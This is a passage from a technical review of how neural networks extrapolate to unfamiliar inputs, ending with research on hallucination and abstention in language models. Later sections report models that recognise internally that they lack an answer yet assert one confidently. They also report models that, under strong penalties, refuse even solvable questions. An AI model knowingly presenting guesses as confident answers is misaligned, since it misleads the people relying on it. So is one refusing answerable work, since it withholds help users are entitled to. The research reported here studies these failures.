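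The second exception occurred in the networks that predicted ages. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, had the opposite effect to Gaussian blur. As the noise increased, the predictions moved away from the OCS, the features at an internal layer became longer, and the predicted ages rose.

Kang and colleagues are not sure why the two corruptions differ. They guess that the network learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, so speckles raise the predicted age. If so, the noise breaks premise 1, because it supplies a pattern that the weights respond to. The higher predicted ages fit this guess but don't confirm it. The predicted ages of blurred faces would help test it, because blur removes wrinkles, and a network that relied mainly on wrinkles should then predict young ages rather than average ones.

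A more general explanation is that noise adds edges and blur removes them. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, measured feature norms in each block of layers of several networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the early blocks, which mostly detect edges, visually busy pictures of scenes had larger norms than familiar pictures. Their norms fell only in deeper blocks, and a shallow network may not have enough layers for that fall to occur. In VGG11, a fairly shallow network, the norm separated simple pictures of house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 98 percent, but the figure was only 83 percent for one set of busy scenes. The age network also had a VGG-style design. If edges are the cause, impulse noise should also increase the feature norm in a network trained on a task unrelated to wrinkles.

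### Large norms in the last block

Yu and colleagues found that unfamiliar images had clearly smaller norms than familiar ones in the second-to-last block of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In the last block before the classifier, unfamiliar images activated the filters strongly and much of this difference disappeared, so the two sets of norms were hard to separate. Kang and colleagues had instead found that the loss of magnitude grew towards the output.

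This contradicts premise 2 for the feature map, but perhaps not for the feature $h$ that reaches the classifier. Yu and colleagues computed the norm of a block's feature map by taking the length of each channel's map over all positions and averaging these lengths over the channels. A ResNet instead averages the values in each channel before its classifier. If a channel has 16 positions and the value 1 at each of them, its length is 4 and its average is 1. If it has the value 4 at one position and 0 at the rest, its length is still 4, but its average is 0.25. An unfamiliar image with a few isolated peaks could therefore have a large norm in the last block and still give the classifier a short feature.

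Yu and colleagues also recalculated the networks' outputs after replacing the last block's norm with the norm from a better block. For the ResNet18, this raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 91.9 to 94.7 percent, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets. The last block's norms had evidently made the network too confident on some unfamiliar images. But the original AUROC was already high, so confidence must have fallen on most unfamiliar images before the correction. If the norms contributed little to that fall, the directions of the features probably caused it, which would be consistent with premise 1.

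They blame the problem partly on the order of operations in a ResNet block, where batch normalisation comes after the convolution and just before the block adds its result to its input. Moving the normalisation to the start of the block raised the average AUROC of the norm from 94.4 to 95.9 percent. The gain was largest for photographs of places, from 84.6 to 90.8 percent, while the score for textures fell slightly. The order doesn't explain everything, though, because Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in networks both with and without batch normalisation.

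The last block isn't weak in every network either. To choose a block without access to unfamiliar images, Yu and colleagues cut training images into nine tiles, shuffled them, and picked the block where this reduced the norm most. For a VGG16 and a MobileNetV3 trained on ImageNet, that was the last block. In the VGG16, that block's norm separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 94 percent.

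### A few very large activations

*ReAct* (2021) instead found abnormally high values in some last-layer units when a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet received photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist dataset. These values made the network overconfident, so the paper proposes capping every activation at a fixed limit.

For example, suppose a familiar feature has 100 units with the value 1, and an unfamiliar feature has 4 units with the value 5. All other units are zero. Both features have a length of 10. If we limit every value to 1, the familiar feature stays the same but the length of the unfamiliar one falls to 2.

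With this change, the false positive rate on four unfamiliar datasets was 31 percent, compared with 56 percent for the best earlier method. This standard measure is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. A few large activations had therefore hidden much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

This finding contradicts premise 2 for individual units, but the whole feature can still be shorter on average for unfamiliar inputs. In the ImageNet ResNet-50 that Park and colleagues studied, the norm after average pooling still separated familiar from unfamiliar images fairly well. Most unfamiliar features in such a network are probably short, and a minority have enough large values to get past a detector.

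In other networks, the same remedy makes detection much worse. When Yu and colleagues applied it to their VGG16, the false positive rate rose from 54 to 99 percent and the AUROC fell to 39 percent, which is worse than chance. Cutting off large activations can only have this effect if they were mainly useful for recognising familiar images. We would expect this from premise 2, so the VGG16 result supports it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) concludes that many detectors may be fitted to the activation patterns of ResNets and may not work as well on other architectures.

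### Dominant directions in the weights

Some work on low-rank components suggests that at least some unfamiliar inputs align closely with the strongest direction of the weights, although premise 1 implies that their features should have little in common with the main directions. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) summarises two earlier findings. The first, known as RankFeat, is that a single dominant component is prominent in the features of unfamiliar images. The second, known as RankWeight, is that the component of a weight matrix with the largest singular value can contribute more to overconfidence on such images than to the classification of familiar ones.

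The new experiments give this idea limited support. Shinohara and Aizawa combined saved versions of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100 and let training adjust the dominant component of the last layer separately from the other weights. Compared with ordinary weight averaging, this raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 70.2 to 74.3 percent on textures and from 72.1 to 75.2 percent on places. It made almost no difference on house numbers.

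Simply removing the dominant components from a fine-tuned network worked less well, with an AUROC on textures of 65.3 percent, compared with 73.2 percent for softmax confidence in the intact network. If these components mainly caused overconfidence, removing them should have helped, so they seem to carry useful information as well. The results are therefore better evidence against a strict version of premise 1, in which unfamiliar features avoid the dominant direction, than against the looser version that Kang and colleagues measured over several directions.

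### Vision transformers and pretrained encoders

The broadest evidence against small norms comes from large pretrained models. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 public ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers and modern convolutional networks. They conclude that the smaller norms Park and colleagues described are not a general pattern, and show that in pretrained models, unfamiliar inputs can produce features with larger norms than familiar ones do. They attribute the earlier results mostly to simple networks and very long training. Long training also produces neural collapse, so this explanation is consistent with the idea that collapse increases the difference between familiar and unfamiliar features.

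SwinV2-B is a transformer that correctly classified 87.1 percent of ordinary ImageNet images. Its feature norms varied widely between and within classes, even on the training data. When norms vary this much among familiar images, a small norm is weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

Müller and Hein studied the consequences for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from a feature to the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the training features vary in each direction. In SwinV2-B, the detector tended to accept short features as familiar and reject long ones, regardless of where the images came from. Many unfamiliar images had short features, so the detector accepted them. On NINCO, a dataset of objects from outside the ImageNet classes, the detector's false positive rate was 58.2 percent.

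Dividing every feature by its length before computing the distance lowered this rate to 31.3 percent. Averaged over all 44 models, the rate on NINCO fell from 53.8 to 42.9 percent. So the directions of the features contain much information about familiarity, and in many of these models the lengths make that information harder to use. This is evidence against relying on premise 2 but not against premise 1.

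Very plain images still often had small features. Müller and Hein also tested 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and pictures in a single colour, and counted a detector as failing on a kind if it accepted more than 10 percent of those images. The original detector failed on 10 kinds with SwinV2-B and on 14 with a vision transformer pretrained by CLIP, a method that learns from images and captions. With normalised features, it didn't fail on any. The feature norm may depend more on how much a picture contains than on how unusual it is, since it is small for a plain colour and large for an unfamiliar animal.

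A model can also be less confident on unfamiliar inputs even when their features are long. When softmax confidence was used to detect unfamiliar inputs, the false positive rate over five unfamiliar datasets was 43 percent for SwinV2-B, a transformer, and 72 percent for a ResNet-50. The transformer's confidence was the better indicator of familiarity, even though its feature norm was less closely linked to familiarity.

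The results from Yu and colleagues, *ReAct*, and Müller and Hein mostly concern new classes, not covariate shift. An animal from a new species can have fur, eyes and legs that strongly activate a network trained on other animals. Long features for such an image are consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that features shrank when a ResNet50 received sketches of familiar objects. A direct test would measure $\|Wh\|$ and the distance from the OCS for pretrained transformers on sketches and corrupted photographs.

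### Scaling an input without limit

Inputs far outside the numerical range of the training data can break the pattern even when they align poorly with the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, like the one in the theorem, the output grows in proportion to the input:

$$f(cx) = c\,f(x) \qquad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

An input 100 times as long therefore makes up for poor alignment that reduces the output to 1 percent of its usual size.

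Biases don't prevent this growth. Hein and colleagues start from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A ray from the origin can't leave a convex region and later return to it, so the ray must eventually stay in one region for good. From there on, the logits are

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha\,Vx + a,$$

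where $\alpha$ is the scaling factor and $V$ and $a$ are fixed. The class with the largest entry in $Vx$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$, while $a$ stays the same. If its lead grows by 0.5 per unit of $\alpha$ in a two-class problem, $\alpha = 20$ gives a lead of about 10 and a confidence of 99.995 percent. The constants that should dominate according to premise 3 become irrelevant.

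Hein and colleagues then measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, before a network reached 99.9 percent confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

The scaled inputs are not valid images, so Hein and colleagues also tested them with all values above 1 reduced to 1. More than 98 percent of these images still got a confidence above 95 percent in all four networks. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, about 88 percent of the values end up at the maximum, so the picture is almost white with scattered specks. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, but here the networks made highly confident predictions on meaningless images with ordinary pixel values, and finding these images did not require a search over individual pixels. Like the faces with impulse noise, these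 pictures combine extreme values with a lot of fine contrast, which may be why both fail to revert to the average prediction.

For regression, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe the growth more precisely in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*. They prove that along any ray, the predictions of a very wide two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error approach a straight line. At a distance $t$ from the origin, the slope differs from its final value by order $1/t$. In their experiments, which also covered deeper and narrower networks, the predictions became linear almost immediately outside the training range, and straight lines fitted to them had an $R^2$ above 0.99.

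A network that departs from the OCS in this way can still be right. Xu and colleagues prove that if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin, the network learns the correct function everywhere, given enough data. Trained on $y = 5x$ with inputs between −1 and 1, a network should predict about 5,000 at $x = 1{,}000$. The OCS is zero, so reverting to it would be worse. Errors outside the training data became much larger when Xu and colleagues held one input variable constant during training, or allowed only negative values for some variables.

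### Constant predictions far from the OCS

A network can also settle to a constant and still break premise 4. The clearest example is the $x^2$ experiment in *Exactness at Inference*, which compared a ReLU, a GELU and a sigmoid network. All three fitted the training range of −3 to 3 almost equally well but behaved differently outside it.

The ReLU network continued roughly along the tangent at the edge of the data. At $x = 3$ the tangent is $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$. The correct answer there is 36, and the label mean is 3.

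The GELU network grew on both sides of the data, although a single GELU unit grows in only one direction and falls to zero in the other. A good fit to a symmetric curve normally needs units that grow in each direction, and in the trained network, 34 of the 64 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Far from the data, the network's slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left.

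Of 15 GELU networks of different widths, 14 did the same. In the remaining one, all the input weights were positive, so every unit was close to zero far to the left, and the prediction returned to the output bias. Kang and colleagues describe this mechanism, which appears here in a network with only one input. This network also had the worst fit among those of its width, and the mechanism does not require the output bias to equal the label mean.

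The sigmoid network did level off, at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A sigmoid unit computes a number between 0 and 1. Far to the right, units with positive input weights approach 1 and the others approach 0, and far to the left the roles are reversed. With output weights $a_i$, input weights $w_i$ and output bias $b$, the two limits are

$$b + \sum_{w_i > 0} a_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad b + \sum_{w_i < 0} a_i.$$

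Both limits are constants, but they depend on fully active units. The features haven't vanished, so these limits aren't the accumulated constants that Kang and colleagues describe. Training constrains the sums only through their effect on predictions between −3 and 3, where many units are partly active, and it doesn't require either sum to equal the label mean.

The difference from the OCS is large. The largest training label is 9. If the training inputs are evenly spread, always predicting 3 gives a mean squared error of 7.2 on the training labels. Always predicting 20 gives 296, and always predicting 23 gives 407.

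Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks also approach a constant prediction far from the training data, but for a different reason. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples, and every bump fades with distance. Far from all the examples, the logits therefore approach zero and the prediction becomes uniform. On data with a 90/10 class split, the model would predict 50/50, whereas the OCS is 90/10.

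### Bounded outputs, normalisation and high dimension

*Exactness at Inference* tries to reconcile these results with those of Kang and colleagues by arguing that they apply to different settings. Softmax outputs cannot grow without limit, normalisation layers keep activations bounded, and in high dimensions distant inputs produce features that make the network output little more than its bias. On this view, divergence occurs in regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, especially those with few inputs. The paper does not test this division experimentally.

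Bounded outputs don't explain why predictions revert to the average. A softmax probability can't exceed 1, but Hein and colleagues proved that the largest probability approaches 1, the furthest it can be from an even split. Reversion also happens without bounded outputs. Kang and colleagues trained networks with unbounded outputs to predict rewards, and the predictions still approached −3.5.

Batch normalisation doesn't stop a ReLU network's outputs from growing along a ray, because after training it acts like fixed weights and biases. Layer normalisation does stop this growth. For example, if the first layer has no bias and layer normalisation follows it, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the activations and their standard deviation by 10. The normalised result doesn't change, so the network gives exactly the same output for $x$, $10x$ and $1{,}000x$.

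But that output is whatever the network predicts for $x$, which may be a confident "cat" along one ray and a confident "dog" along another. Layer normalisation therefore gives each direction its own constant, whereas reversion requires the same constant for all directions. This limited role fits the earlier experiments, in which layer normalisation made predictions on larger proteins less extreme but had little effect on the trends that Kang and colleagues measured.

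The effect of high dimension has been tested least. It probably matters because an image can be unfamiliar without being a scaled-up training image, which is the reason Pearce and colleagues gave for warning against two-dimensional toy problems. Kang and colleagues tested images that pointed in new directions, whereas the inputs to the $x^2$ networks could differ from the training data only in size. The pattern may therefore depend on whether inputs change in direction or in length, with the number of dimensions only determining which changes are possible.

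The scaled noise supports this interpretation. Those inputs had 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and the networks still became almost certain once the noise was scaled up enough. The adversarial digits are a problem for both versions because predictions moved away from the OCS even though the inputs had many dimensions and ordinary pixel values and the networks had softmax outputs. A change of direction leads to reversion only if the weights respond weakly to the new direction.

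*Exactness at Inference* also argues that predictions that settle to a constant can be more dangerous than ones that diverge, because a plausible mid-range value attracts less suspicion than an absurd one. This is a reasonable worry about a network that outputs only a mean, since a predicted age of 35 for an unrecognisable face looks like any other prediction. A rising standard deviation or an even split between classes would give some warning, but if the classes were split 90/10 in the training data, a classifier that fell back on those frequencies would still look confident.

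## Choosing what the network falls back on

The OCS depends only on the loss and the training labels. The network's designer chooses the loss and often has some say over the labels. If networks revert to the OCS on unfamiliar inputs, the designer can decide how the network should handle those inputs and set up training so that the OCS leads to that behaviour. Kang and colleagues tried this with image classifiers that could abstain from naming a class.

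### A classifier that can abstain

They used the reward-prediction networks described earlier (+1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one, 0 for abstaining) and had the system take the action with the highest predicted reward. If a class has a probability $p$ of being correct, naming it earns on average

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 80 percent. A well-calibrated network should therefore abstain unless it is more than 80 percent sure of a class.

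With ten equally common classes, the OCS is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to the OCS will abstain. It can also abstain without reverting completely. If the predicted reward for the best class falls linearly from +1 to −3.5, it drops below zero after 22 percent of the distance.

Kang and colleagues compared this method with two others on CIFAR-10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets. The first was a standard classifier trained with cross-entropy, which always predicts the most probable class. The second, which they call an oracle, was a classifier whose probabilities they recalibrated on the shifted test data, and it abstained whenever its confidence was below the threshold that the rewards imply. Only the oracle had access to the shifted data, so its results indicate roughly how much reward was available.

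All three methods earned similar rewards on the training distribution. As the shift increased, the reward-prediction networks and the oracle abstained more often, but the standard classifier did not. Under these rewards, a model that always answers earns an average of −1.5 per image at 50 percent accuracy. The advantage of reward prediction over the standard classifier grew with the shift and was large compared with the gap between reward prediction and the oracle.

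The abstentions are also better evidence about individual images than the average predicted rewards, because the system would never abstain on the ten confidently classified cars from the earlier example. Shrinking all the outputs by a common factor would not cause abstention either, because the largest output would stay the largest. The system abstains on an image only if every class has a lower predicted reward than abstaining. A network could still abstain without predicting the OCS. For example, a network that assigns equal probability to "automobile" and "truck" should predict −1.5 for both, which would also lead it to abstain.

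The comparison leaves out an obvious competitor, a standard classifier that abstains whenever its softmax confidence is below 80 percent, without recalibration. This classifier would also abstain if its probabilities reverted to an even split. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to have a cautious option that the OCS favours, but not that predicting rewards works better than a confidence threshold. Kang and colleagues say that their method is probably no better than the best existing ones.

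### When the best constant is a guess

Suppose a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ instead of 4. For a class that makes up a share $\pi$ of the training labels, the OCS is

$$\pi - \lambda(1-\pi) = (1+\lambda)\pi - \lambda.$$

This is positive when $\pi$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is also the confidence a calibrated network needs before it should answer. Reversion leads to abstention only if the most common class's share is below this threshold.

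| Penalty $\lambda$ | Confidence needed | OCS for each of ten equal classes | OCS for the common class in a 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 80% | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 91% | −8.9 | −0.1 |

With a penalty of only 0.1 for a wrong answer and ten equally common classes, naming any class is slightly better than abstaining, because a blind guess is right 10 percent of the time and only has to be right about 9 percent of the time. A network close to the OCS would therefore guess on every unfamiliar image, and any remaining signal would determine which class it named. Guessing is the correct policy for these rewards, so a designer who wants the network to be cautious needs a higher penalty.

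Unbalanced classes cause a more serious problem. In the 90/10 example, even a penalty of 4 makes the common class the best constant choice. If the common class is "healthy" and the rare one is "ill", a network that reverts to the OCS would label an unreadable scan healthy. A penalty above 9 would make it abstain, but the network would then need more than 90 percent confidence to answer on an ordinary scan. The designer can't set the fallback and the confidence threshold for familiar inputs separately by adjusting the penalty alone. Rebalancing the training data would change the fallback without changing the threshold, but it would distort the network's probabilities for a population in which illness is rare.

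### Blind guesses in finetuned language models

Large language models usually learn in two stages. Pretraining on a vast collection of text gives them most of their knowledge, and finetuning on a smaller set of examples teaches them how to respond to questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied what a finetuned model falls back on when a question requires knowledge it didn't get from pretraining.

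Their hypothesis is that it makes the best blind guess for the finetuning examples that were themselves unfamiliar to the pretrained model:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \mathcal D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal L(P, s_i).$$

Here $\mathcal D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar finetuning examples, $s_i$ is the target answer or reward for example $i$, and $P$ is a distribution over answers that ignores the question. The formula is the same as for the OCS, except that the sum leaves out the familiar examples. Finetuning on familiar examples can build on associations the model already has. The model has little to build on for an unfamiliar example, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get.

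They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by scoring the pretrained model's response to it. On TriviaQA, they counted a question as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong.

In the MMLU experiment, half the finetuning examples were familiar and half unfamiliar. For one model, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D in both halves. For the other, they were spread evenly in the familiar half but split equally between B and C in the unfamiliar half. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over the four letters and the second model's approached 50/50 between B and C. The ordinary OCS for the second model, computed over all its labels, would be 37.5 percent each for B and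 C and 12.5 percent each for A and D. The result therefore suggests that the model falls back on a guess fitted to the unfamiliar examples alone.

One experiment compared three models trained on TriviaQA. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question, and it gave that response more often on less familiar test questions. The third had the same share of "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and its responses did not vary with familiarity. The share of these labels therefore can't explain why the last two models behaved differently.

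The measure of familiarity has a weakness on MMLU, where it depends on the probability that the pretrained model gives to the correct letter. If the model has no information about a question, it gives each of the four letters 25 percent, but if it strongly favors a wrong letter, it might give the correct one only 1 percent. The measure then rates the second case as less familiar, although the model may have learned something false about the topic rather than nothing.

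Kang, Wallace and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model samples responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A correct answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. Abstaining earned −3 under one scheme and 0 under the other. A blind guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the models that got −3 for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, and those that got 0 increasingly abstained. Results on TriviaQA were similar. All these models had already learned to abstain on some questions before reinforcement learning began, so their sampled responses included abstentions that training could make more or less likely.

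### Reward models that underestimate

Checking every claim in a longer text takes a lot of work, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to score the responses. This network can also receive claims that its training did not cover. In another experiment, Kang, Wallace and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The predictions for unfamiliar answers moved towards 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, and towards 0 when they were all wrong.

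A reward model that scores unfamiliar claims too highly is particularly harmful, because it trains the language model to invent details. The researchers therefore wanted a conservative reward model, which gives low scores to claims it can't evaluate. They trained it on text written by the same pretrained model it was built from. When this model writes about something unfamiliar, it mostly gets the facts wrong, so the unfamiliar examples mostly receive low rewards. A stronger model's text can contain many true facts that the reward model can't verify, and training on them leads it to score unfamiliar details highly.

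They compared the two kinds of reward model on short biographies and on plots of books and films. The conservative model learned from text written by Llama 2 7B, and the standard model learned from text written by GPT-3.5. For both, each true fact added 2 to the reward and each false fact subtracted 3. The table gives the average share of facts that were true after each kind of training.

| Task | Ordinary finetuning | Standard reward model | Conservative reward model |
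|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The language models produced about as many true facts with the conservative reward model as with the standard one, but far fewer false ones, so the improvement did not come from writing less about everything. Unlike the conservative reward model, the standard one greatly overestimated the rewards of unfamiliar text.

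However, the conservative reward model had learned from text by a Llama model, the same kind of text it scored during reinforcement learning, while the standard one had learned only from GPT-3.5's text. Some of the benefit could come from this closer match rather than from the low scores for unfamiliar claims. Training a reward model on GPT-3.5's text, but with low rewards for every fact unfamiliar to Llama, could separate the two effects.

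### Recognising an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues describe the 2023 findings as a similar phenomenon in networks without pretraining, where the fallback reflects the whole training set. But the image classifiers had also never seen sketches or noisy cars during training, while the language models had seen many unfamiliar questions during finetuning and were tested on questions from the same datasets. A language model that had learned to say "I don't know" when it lacked the answer only had to apply this rule to new questions of the same kind.

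To do this, the model has to recognise which questions are unfamiliar. Shrinking features could in principle let it do so. If unfamiliar finetuning questions produced small features, training would fit the model's bias terms to the labels of those questions, and these constants would then dominate the output on other unfamiliar questions. But the paper doesn't show that any features shrank, and Llama 2 has no bias terms in which to store "I don't know". More likely, something in the model's activations marks the question as unfamiliar, and finetuning links that mark to a response.

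Later work suggests that recognising that a question can't be answered and declining to answer it are separate abilities. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, register internally whether a problem is solvable but often don't abstain when it isn't. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. On questions that called for abstaining, two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less often than the models they were built from, and they often gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed uncertainty.

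The blind-guess account is a plausible explanation. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. The Llama models learned to guess under a scheme that ranks responses the same way, with +2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or abstaining. A model can detect that it lacks the answer and still guess, because its training rewarded guessing.

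Recognition also seems to be a matter of degree. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist and found that the models treated them much like rare real ones. This is easier to explain if a model responds to how little it has learned about a name than if it has a separate way of detecting names it has never encountered.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, make a similar argument about model evaluation. If a test counts only correct answers, even a guess with a tiny chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, and developers tend to keep the models that score best on such tests. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in each question. The confidence needed to answer is then $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, as derived above, so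 a penalty of 4 again requires 80 percent confidence.

Four leading models of late 2025 were tested this way on 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test. The models abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so they would have done better by never answering.

A simple remedy was to have the model generate two answers and abstain unless they agreed. For Gemini 3 Pro under the ordinary instructions, this lowered the share of wrong answers from about 28 to 9 percent, but it lowered accuracy from 71 to 61 percent. Choosing between the two versions by accuracy would therefore favor the one with about three times as many wrong answers.

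Comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question works well for detecting errors if the errors are often random guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which makes an earlier version of this argument, reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the same person's birthday. A model that falls back on one fixed distribution over dates can still give a different, specific answer each time. Two random dates would match only about once in 365 attempts, whereas two answers based on knowledge would usually match.

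Stating the penalty in the prompt had even less effect in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025). The paper tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, with penalties as high as 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1 percent of questions while getting more than 10 percent wrong. Abstaining may be easier on SimpleQA because it asks for obscure facts, and a missing fact is probably easier to notice than a mistake in a long calculation.

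Changing the training reward worked much better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2 percent, and the model abstained on 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones. On difficult mathematics problems, a larger model's error rate fell from 11.4 percent without a penalty to 2.75 percent with a penalty of 10, but it abstained on 34 percent of the problems.

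These results and two other papers support the idea that rewards determine the fallback. *TruthRL* (2025) used a penalty of 1 so that training would favour abstaining over a wrong answer, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) controlled the balance between accuracy and hallucination by varying the reward for abstaining. As with the Llama experiments, most of this evidence comes from test questions that resemble the training questions, but Mohamadi and colleagues report that the trade-off also held when they trained a model on one set of medical questions and tested it on another.

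### Models that stop answering

A stronger penalty doesn't always produce more careful answers. With a penalty of 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model abstained on everything. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97 percent of the easy puzzles early in training but only 10 percent later. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of this kind can push a model into an "abstention trap" before it has explored enough correct answers.

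Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of being right on each question in one half of its training set, and a 20 percent chance on each question in the other half. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 4, answering earns 0.5 on average in the first half and −3 in the second. The ideal policy is to answer only the first half. But if the decision to answer depends partly on something common to all questions, such as a general readiness to answer, training reduces that readiness, because answering everything loses 1.25 per question on average. The model then also answers fewer of the questions it could get right.

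The process is hard to reverse. If the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function and $v$ is the score that controls answering, the effect of the reward on $v$ is proportional to

$$\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v)).$$

This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1 percent of the time. A model that rarely answers rarely receives the reward that an answer would have earned. Developers usually add a KL divergence penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that the penalty's effect on $v$ contains the same factor, so it also weakens when the model rarely answers. In their tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the rule took no more than ten training steps to suppress answers to questions that the model could still solve.

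GRPO, a popular training method, can also cancel the effect of the chosen penalty's size. It samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one correct answer, the correct answer gets a normalised reward of +2.65. If the one answer is instead wrong and gets a reward of −4, its normalised reward is −2.65. The penalty of 4 then has the same weight as the reward of 1, so once answers become rare, training favours answering when confidence is above 50 percent instead of 80 percent.

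Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer and report its confidence. Training rewards accurate confidence reports, and the system applies a confidence threshold only after training. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration, and models answered more questions.

Kang and colleagues' image classifiers already worked in much the same way. A predicted reward of $5c - 4$ is equivalent to a reported confidence of $c$. If $Y$ is 1 when the class is correct and 0 otherwise, the squared error is

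$$\big((5c-4) - (5Y-4)\big)^2 = 25\,(c - Y)^2,$$

which is 25 times the error that Che and colleagues penalise in confidence reports. The classifiers chose between answering and abstaining only after predicting every reward, so they could not stop learning about a class by abstaining too often. For this purpose, predicting rewards may be safer than using the same rewards for reinforcement learning.

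### Errors about familiar facts

The blind-guess account concerns questions the model can't answer. Finetuning on unfamiliar facts can also damage knowledge the model already has, and this damage seems to have a different cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, finetuned language models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. As the models learned the unknown facts, their accuracy on other facts they had known fell by about 15 percentage points. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable.

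Kaplan and colleagues conclude that finetuning on unknown facts causes forgetting mainly through interference between similar names. For example, learning that the invented place "Bergadena" is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names and others with random identifiers, and it learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the identifiers reduced it by 4 points at most. This is evidence against another explanation, that finetuning on unknown facts teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge. With 10,000 facts, names that the model represented as more similar to real cities also caused more forgetting.

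This is good evidence against a general habit of guessing, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim about unfamiliar questions. Random identifiers are easy to recognise, so a model could learn to guess for them without changing how it answers questions about Milan. The findings also show another harm from finetuning on correct answers that the model doesn't know. Replacing those answers with "I don't know" would avoid teaching the new facts, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test whether it prevents the interference.

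Language models still seldom indicate that an answer is a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt in only 25 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 11 percent of their correct ones. The wording separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 56 percent, and 40 percent of the answers that expressed no doubt were wrong.
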